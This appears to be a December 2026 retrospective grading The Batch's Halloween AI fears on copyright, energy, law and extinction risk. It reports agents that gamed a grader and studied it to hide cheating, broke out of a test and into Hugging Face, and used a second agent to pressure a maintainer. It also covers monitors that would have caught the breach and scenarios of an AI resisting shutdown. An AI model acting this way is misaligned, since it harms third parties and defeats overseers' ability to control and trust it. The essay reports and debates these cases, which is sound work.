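The 2023 issue described a wave of lawsuits by artists, authors, programmers and a record company against AI developers. The staff expected courts to decide the disputes "case by case and country by country" until legislators set a clear standard. Courts have since ruled case by case, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) summarizes the main decisions. In June 2025 two California judges ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries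 to build a rival legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books.

Two years later the fear was that publishers would block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training AI. The share of regularly updated sites asking crawlers to stay away had risen from about 1 percent to 5 percent between 2023 and 2024. Some sites had good reason to block them, such as Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation and got a $5,000 bandwidth bill after one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes. The staff expected publishers and developers to keep trying to outwit each other, and rich companies to pay for licenses.

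Data has become more expensive and more contested, but models have kept improving. Both data fears have partly come true, and both verdicts have held up. The $1.5 billion settlement also supports the 2025 warning that access to good data would come to depend on wealth, since few developers could survive paying that much.

In The Batch's 2026 Halloween issue, the staff also worried about users' data, asking whether AI tools were taking their users' best ideas. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on the Navier–Stokes problem with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. On September 8, a day after they posted proofs about related equations, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem. People at OpenAI had heard rumors of the pair's work. OpenAI said that the pair's prompts from the previous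 two months could not have influenced its system, but it did not comment on earlier ones. Buckmaster, who had opted out of letting his data be used for training, didn't believe the company.

A similar dispute followed on September 23, when Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on user transcripts. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that the agents had received more human guidance than Anthropic suggested.

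Neither case proves that a company trained on a user's unpublished work. But OpenAI has confirmed a different kind of leak, in which its agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at links that weren't publicly listed. OpenAI could not notify the people affected because the agents had removed the account information. The fear has partly come true, but it is too soon for a final verdict.

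### Energy

The 2024 issue cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers' electricity demand would grow by 160 percent between 2023 and 2030. The implied total still looks about right. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reported that the International Energy Agency expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Growth of 160 percent would reach that level from about 385 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the agency estimated that data centers used about 415 in 2024.

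Goldman Sachs was much further off on AI's share of the growth. It attributed about a fifth to AI, whereas the agency attributes about three quarters of the increase it expects to AI facilities, though the periods and definitions differ.

The staff feared that AI would drain power supplies and cause shortages. That fear is partly borne out, but so far a lack of power has mostly held back AI instead. The agency found that projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and that some will never be built. The staff's verdict is too vague to score, because they said only that the problem needed both short- and long-term approaches, and then listed ways AI could save energy.

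### Law

In 2021 the staff complained that governments were doing too little to regulate AI. The Batch's *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI Including Tech Giants, Explosive Drones, Surveillance Democracies* described most attempts as "more bark than bite" and argued that the behavior of some large companies had strengthened the case for regulation. In 2024 the fear was instead that regulation would kill innovation.

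The main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for unintended harms caused by their largest models and required a way to shut those models down in an emergency. The staff pointed out that nobody could guarantee a shutdown of an open-weight model that others had copied and changed. They called Governor Gavin Newsom's veto "a narrow escape" and warned that legislators might return with a modified bill. Legislators later passed SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the liability and shutdown rules the staff had objected to.

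The staff also expected the EU's AI Act to change how developers train and use AI worldwide. They noted that Meta had already limited its Llama 3 models in Europe and that Apple had delayed some features there. Since then the EU has postponed much of the law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover hiring software. In 2022 the staff had presented the planned law as a check on biased hiring algorithms, so the delay also affects people they had worried about then. The EU is enforcing other parts of the Act. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic their first requests under the Act, over agents that had escaped from tests.

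The most forceful intervention came through export controls, which the staff hadn't been watching, rather than a safety law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government was in effect licensing models, even though the president's executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework. Ng had campaigned against licensing in 2023. But Anthropic's models were back by July 1, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released newer flagships in November.

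The fear has not been borne out, and the verdict was too alarmist. The staff warned that laws already in place or on the way seriously threatened innovation, but over the next two years AI advanced faster than before. This isn't a full test of strict regulation, since the heaviest European duties haven't started.

### Weapons, chips, art and two other fears

| Fear | Verdict at the time | Situation by December 2026 | Fear | Verdict |
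|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (2021, 2025) | A ban was still possible in 2021; by 2025 the weapons were "here" | Wide use of partly autonomous drones; talks on rules but no treaty | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| Chip shortage (2022) | Prepare to work with older chips | Taiwan still supplies the US; export controls hold China back | Not borne out | Partly borne out |
| AI-made art displaces artists (2021) | AI complements artists and will keep improving | A flood of AI music with few listeners | Partly borne out | Borne out |
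| Model collapse (2024) | Not a near-term risk | Models trained partly on AI-generated data keep improving | Not borne out | Borne out |
| Chatbot-fed delusions (2025) | Troubling but very rare | Lawsuits and new limits for minors; signs of distress among many users | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |

The staff's accounts of autonomous weapons became steadily darker. In 2021 their main example was a reported attack in Libya by drones that found their own targets. By 2025 Ukraine was using small swarms of drones that coordinated themselves and could attack on their own, although people decided in advance when the drones could kill. Diplomacy has been slower. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments had agreed to start drafting rules after 13 years of discussion. They gave experts two years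 and left open whether the rules would be binding.

In 2022, The Batch's staff feared that China would cut off American access to Taiwan's chip factories. Instead, US export controls left China short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The staff's advice on making do with weaker chips was therefore most useful to Chinese developers.

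The music streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

The staff had good evidence for staying calm about model collapse. The researchers who first described the problem trained each model only on the output of the one before it. Mixing in 10 percent real data greatly slowed the decline, and developers never had to stop using real data.

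The verdict on delusions gave too little weight to the number of people who might be at risk. Two days before the issue appeared, OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed at the time. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, and many of them were probably ill already, but it means that a very large number of vulnerable people were talking to a chatbot that might agree with them. The newsletter AI Week reported that Character.AI, one of the companies bereaved families had sued, planned to limit and then block open-ended chats for users under 18.

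### Misjudged and missing harms

The staff were usually right to be calm about threats to AI's progress, such as a shortage of money or data. Their reassurance was less reliable when it depended on what AI couldn't yet do, as with programming, or on a harm being rare, as with delusions. They also sometimes worried too much about whether AI was progressing. In 2024 they warned that if test questions had leaked into training data, nobody could know whether models were really improving. Models have since proved previously unpublished mathematical results, which leaked test answers cannot explain.

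Cybersecurity is the most important gap in the Halloween fears. An item on AI-assisted crime in the 2023 issue described cloned voices and chatbots built for fraud. The staff called AI security "a real problem", and they were right. But none of the nine fears in 2024 and 2025 was about crime or hacking. In spring 2026, a regular issue of The Batch, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Problem, Dark DNA Unveiled, Pitfalls for Assistive Models*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, 99 percent of them still unfixed. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. By September, Ng considered cybersecurity the biggest change in AI risk.

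The damage has been smaller than readers might expect from those numbers. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that security testers had carried out most of the important hacks, but that the world was living on "borrowed time". Around then, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an operation that included hijacking one of the exchange's AI tools. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the other steps needed no AI.

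The staff also gave little attention to the use of deepfakes, or convincing fake images and recordings, to harass women. Their 2019 item on deepfakes was about public trust in institutions such as banks and elections, and it mentioned only in passing that harassment of individual women had so far been the main use. No later Halloween issue up to 2025 gave sexual deepfakes an item of their own. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people took effect on December 2, 2026.

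## Could AI cause human extinction? Ng's case and the case against it

The Batch's Halloween issues from 2019 to 2025 carried only one staff-written item about AI turning against humanity, and it opened the first of those issues. "AI Goes Rogue" imagined a program that becomes sentient, improves itself, and enslaves or exterminates people. The Batch called it "pure speculation" that general intelligence would emerge from machines taught to play games or solve linguistic puzzles. Experts' guesses about when AGI would arrive ranged from 10 to nearly 200 years, so The Batch told worried readers there was "plenty of time to work on safeguards". For the time being, the staff were more concerned about people misusing AI, and they suggested international agreements like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

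The staff attributed the guesses to a 2016 book by Martin Ford, *The Truth About AI*. They seem to have meant his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, whose subtitle includes those words. Ford asked his interviewees, among them Ng, Bengio and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for the year by which AGI would be at least 50 percent likely. Each date therefore left a large chance that AGI would come sooner, so "plenty of time" was a bolder conclusion than it looked.

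In 2022 The Batch dismissed reports that chatbots had become conscious, including a claim by a Google engineer who had published conversations in which the company's LaMDA chatbots discussed a fear of being turned off. The staff saw no evidence of consciousness but added that science cannot verify self-awareness in a computer, so neither the fear of conscious chatbots nor the staff's dismissal of it can be checked. They were much more worried about chemical weapons designed with AI, though they admitted that the tests they favored might miss threats nobody had thought of and that limits would need broad international agreement.

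Ng then took up the subject himself in his 2023 and 2024 letters. The 2025 email's web address contains the words "scheming models", but neither version of The Batch (2025) has an item about them. The 2026 issue led with runaway agents.

### The agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents powered by unreleased models could hack. It meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 700 broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to several of its server clusters, according to The Batch. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,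 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days.

The agents were trying to pass a test. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but kept going to learn how the grader worked so they could hide the cheating. OpenAI blamed training that had reinforced cheating, tasks the agents couldn't finish, and agents adopting goals from one another. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said that monitors that track a model's reasoning would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance, but it hadn't used them on these tests. OpenAI has since cut its riskier research environments off from the live internet, and Anthropic has done the same for all its internal tests.

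Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into outside systems during security tests, though Google said its agents stopped each time before finishing. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing example tasks on random web pages, had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of organizations harmed by its agents.

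The Halloween staff acknowledged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had recognized the intrusion as unethical and gone ahead anyway. But the staff told readers there was no need to panic, and called for better engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in AI development.

### Ng's case

Ng's main complaint is that nobody can tell him specifically how AI would cause human extinction. In his 2023 letter in The Batch, he described seeking out people who worried about it. Some mentioned a bioweapon made with AI's help, and others thought AI might wipe out humans inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He couldn't prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us. His argument puts the burden of proof on the people giving the warning,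 which is reasonable when they also want costly laws.

He thought the warnings were already doing harm. High school students had told one of his companies that they were wary of AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. Large companies were using the same fear to lobby for licensing rules that would hold back open-weight models, which compete with their own.

In December 2023 he gave the US Senate a number. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke an AI takeover into three steps and estimated the chance of each:

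| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons | Less than 1 in 100 |
| All three, over the next 100 years | 1 in 10 million |

At that rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, but considered the risk "vanishingly small". He also warned that people overestimate the likelihood of unlikely disasters that are easy to picture.

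Ng was nearly as skeptical about bioweapons, because an attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work. He expected that drug companies would be able to create many new cures quickly and cheaply before a terrorist group could create a dangerous organism, and he proposed treating those cures as an early warning sign. The sign is useful because anyone can watch for it, but it could come late, since new drugs have to go through years of safety trials that a weapon doesn't need.

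In his 2024 letter in The Batch, Ng tried to explain why knowledgeable people hold views that he considers extreme. He had seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. They then felt obliged to stay consistent with the position they had taken in public.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Ng wrote in The Batch that he saw no increase in the risk of extinction. He was unimpressed by reports of a "swarm" of 1,200 agents, because his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he wrote. He thought the agents' main advantage was that they are relentless, and that defenders would win in the long run because they know more about their own systems. He also pointed out that people could already get open-weight models without guardrails, and the world had not ended.

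### The critics' case

Hinton answered Ng within days of the 2023 letter. He rejected the idea that the warnings were a conspiracy by big technology companies and pointed out that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Hinton argues that AI systems have an advantage over brains because they can copy themselves and share what they learn, as described in University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He therefore expects them to overtake people, and doubts that people could then stay in charge. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing that task to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the same Senate forum as Ng. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo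 Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, similarly argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems, and that the approach of the past fifty years would not work for such systems.

Bengio's New Year hope for 2023 didn't mention catastrophe, but by that autumn VentureBeat quoted him as saying that the major risks of AI were "keeping me up at night". In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, he offered an explanation for agents' misbehavior. Developers first train a model to imitate text, most of it by people pursuing their own goals. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Bengio argues that the resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so a system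 may do both without anyone asking it to. Agents whose goals overlap also have reason to cooperate.

Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. He expects the damage to grow as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is trustworthy by design, with CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany. He also wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The Batch's staff made the same comparison at Halloween in 2019, but only about human misuse of AI.

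Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the most alarming estimates. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He put the risk near 50 percent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not the board.

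Christiano's figure for one year is a million times Ng's figure for a century, but Christiano's is for an AI takeover and Ng's is for human extinction. In Christiano's definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This could happen without extinction, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

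### Are the scenarios specific enough?

Christiano's scenario is more detailed than the ones Ng heard in 2023. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano said an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. He said it could also spread confusion about whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

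Something like this has happened on a tiny scale, according to a story Field relays from Christiano. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. Still, pressuring one maintainer is much easier than holding off a government, and each added step makes a scenario less likely.

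Ng's method deals with that problem well because it puts a number on each step, but events have undermined some of his reasons for the numbers. He thought AI was unlikely to go rogue partly because the best systems had already learned that people want them to obey the law. The Hugging Face agents had learned this too, and it didn't stop them. He also expected other AI systems to warn people, but OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another. Systems from rival companies might be better monitors. Finally, he counted only scenarios in which everyone dies, which leaves out a permanent loss of control.

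Multiplying single guesses also hides how uncertain they are. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends averaging the result over a range of possible values, such as experts' answers to a poll. Suppose someone sees a 90 percent chance that Ng's 1 in 10 million is right and a 10 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times Ng's estimate. Ng distrusts averages of people's opinions. He asked the Senate to fund government agencies to work out realistic scenarios and estimate the chance of each. If the agencies did this in public and let critics challenge every number, both sides would at least learn which step they disagree about.

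### Bugs or training?

Ng blamed the Hugging Face breach on "buggy sandboxing and monitoring" (a sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely). Hugging Face's own analysis of 17,600 actions that the agents took in its systems supports him, tracing most of them to faulty test setups and monitoring. But a better sandbox would only have kept the agents in. OpenAI attributed their attempts to get out to its training, as Bengio does. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that even OpenAI had missed the point because it saw the problem as mostly prosaic.

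The Halloween staff were reassured that the agents had one narrow goal. Bengio's theory makes that less comforting, because a system pursuing a narrow goal can do great damage without being hostile to people.

Ng also objects to reporters who treat agents as if they were people. He wrote that nobody blames the hammer when someone misses a nail and dents the wall. Bengio agrees that developers are responsible, and uses words such as "seek" and "try" only as shorthand for what training produces. The bigger weakness in Ng's comparison is that today's agents are not predictable, as he concedes. He expects sound engineering to make them extremely safe.

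The next few years should test these views. If Ng is right, incidents will become rarer and milder as companies fix their bugs, even while models improve, but if Bengio is right, incidents will get worse until training changes. Fewer incidents in tests wouldn't be enough to show that Ng is right, since cutting an agent off from the internet doesn't change what it would do with access. Models can also recognize a test and adjust their behavior, as Christiano warned. Honest reports of how agents behave in ordinary use would be better evidence.

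### Motives

In September 2026 Ng wrote that fear of AI was spreading through what looked like "a well orchestrated PR campaign". Constantin (2026), in the Next Web article *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, traced the spread to an Anthropic researcher who resigned on September 8 and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, and tech workers soon turned its format into a joke. Constantin found that people had imitated the post rather than coordinated a campaign.

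People's opinions about the risk don't always match their financial interests. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Christiano, who helps govern a company's foundation, is asking that company to slow down. Ng sells AI courses and invests in AI startups. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, agreed with Ng about the risk but thought some of the technology leaders issuing warnings were sincere, just wrong.

Internal messages or payments could prove that someone organized a campaign, but they wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous. Ng made much the same point in 2024, when he wrote that arguments about substance carry the most weight.

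### Pausing and regulation

Ng opposes a pause because he thinks adversaries wouldn't slow down. He also argues that engineers have to discover problems before they can fix them, so a ten-year pause would delay safety fixes by about ten years.

Christiano's proposal is much narrower. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take 6 to 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries about the same adversaries as Ng, because a rival that had stolen American companies' methods could race ahead if those companies later had to slow down for safety. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

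Ng's point about delayed fixes is weaker against this plan, because developers could keep studying the models they already have. His point about rivals is harder to answer, because other companies could use a pause to catch up. Christiano thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but admitted that few people share his view. The dispute depends partly on whether researchers can solve the important safety problems using existing models, or will only discover those problems in stronger ones. A short pause in which companies published what they learned would help answer that question.

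The breach also exposes a gap in Ng's approach to regulation. He told the Senate that governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, and not the underlying technology, as they do with cars and blenders but not electric motors. He counted a model still in testing as technology. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while their models were still in testing, so rules for applications would not have covered them.

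### How soon?

Ng expects engineers to learn from a long series of small failures. They can do that if AI is decades away from surpassing people, but may get few chances if it is a year away. Christiano sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, and cites the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

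In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 5 percent. The survey predates reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to what the respondents think now.

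Anyone can check Christiano's forecast in November 2027, but a year without superintelligence wouldn't prove him wrong, since he considers that outcome twice as likely as superintelligence arriving. Ng's Turing-AGI Test could help establish when AGI has arrived, but by then it would be late to start on safeguards.

### Grades

| Year and verdict | Tested so far | Still untested | Fear | Verdict |
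|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: AGI is speculative, with "plenty of time" to prepare | No takeover in seven years, but language models gained very broad abilities | Whether safeguards will be ready | Not borne out | Partly borne out |
| 2023: extinction fears are overblown (Ng) | Agents broke rules that they recognized | The risk of extinction itself | Not borne out | Too early to grade |
| 2026: improve engineering instead of pausing | Agents coordinated and broke into outside systems, on a much smaller scale than feared | Whether the fixes will work on stronger models | Partly borne out | Too early to grade |

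In 2019, The Batch's staff correctly judged that misuse by people was the more pressing danger. But they wrongly dismissed the idea that training on language could lead to general abilities, so they overestimated how much time remained.

Humanity's survival since 2023 is weak evidence for Ng's letter, because most of the people he criticized also expected humanity to survive those three years. His request for specific scenarios has held up better than his confidence that none would be plausible.

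OpenAI already had monitors that it believes would have caught the breach, which is one good piece of evidence for the staff's 2026 advice. Christiano also expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, so success with today's agents would not settle whether people could control it.
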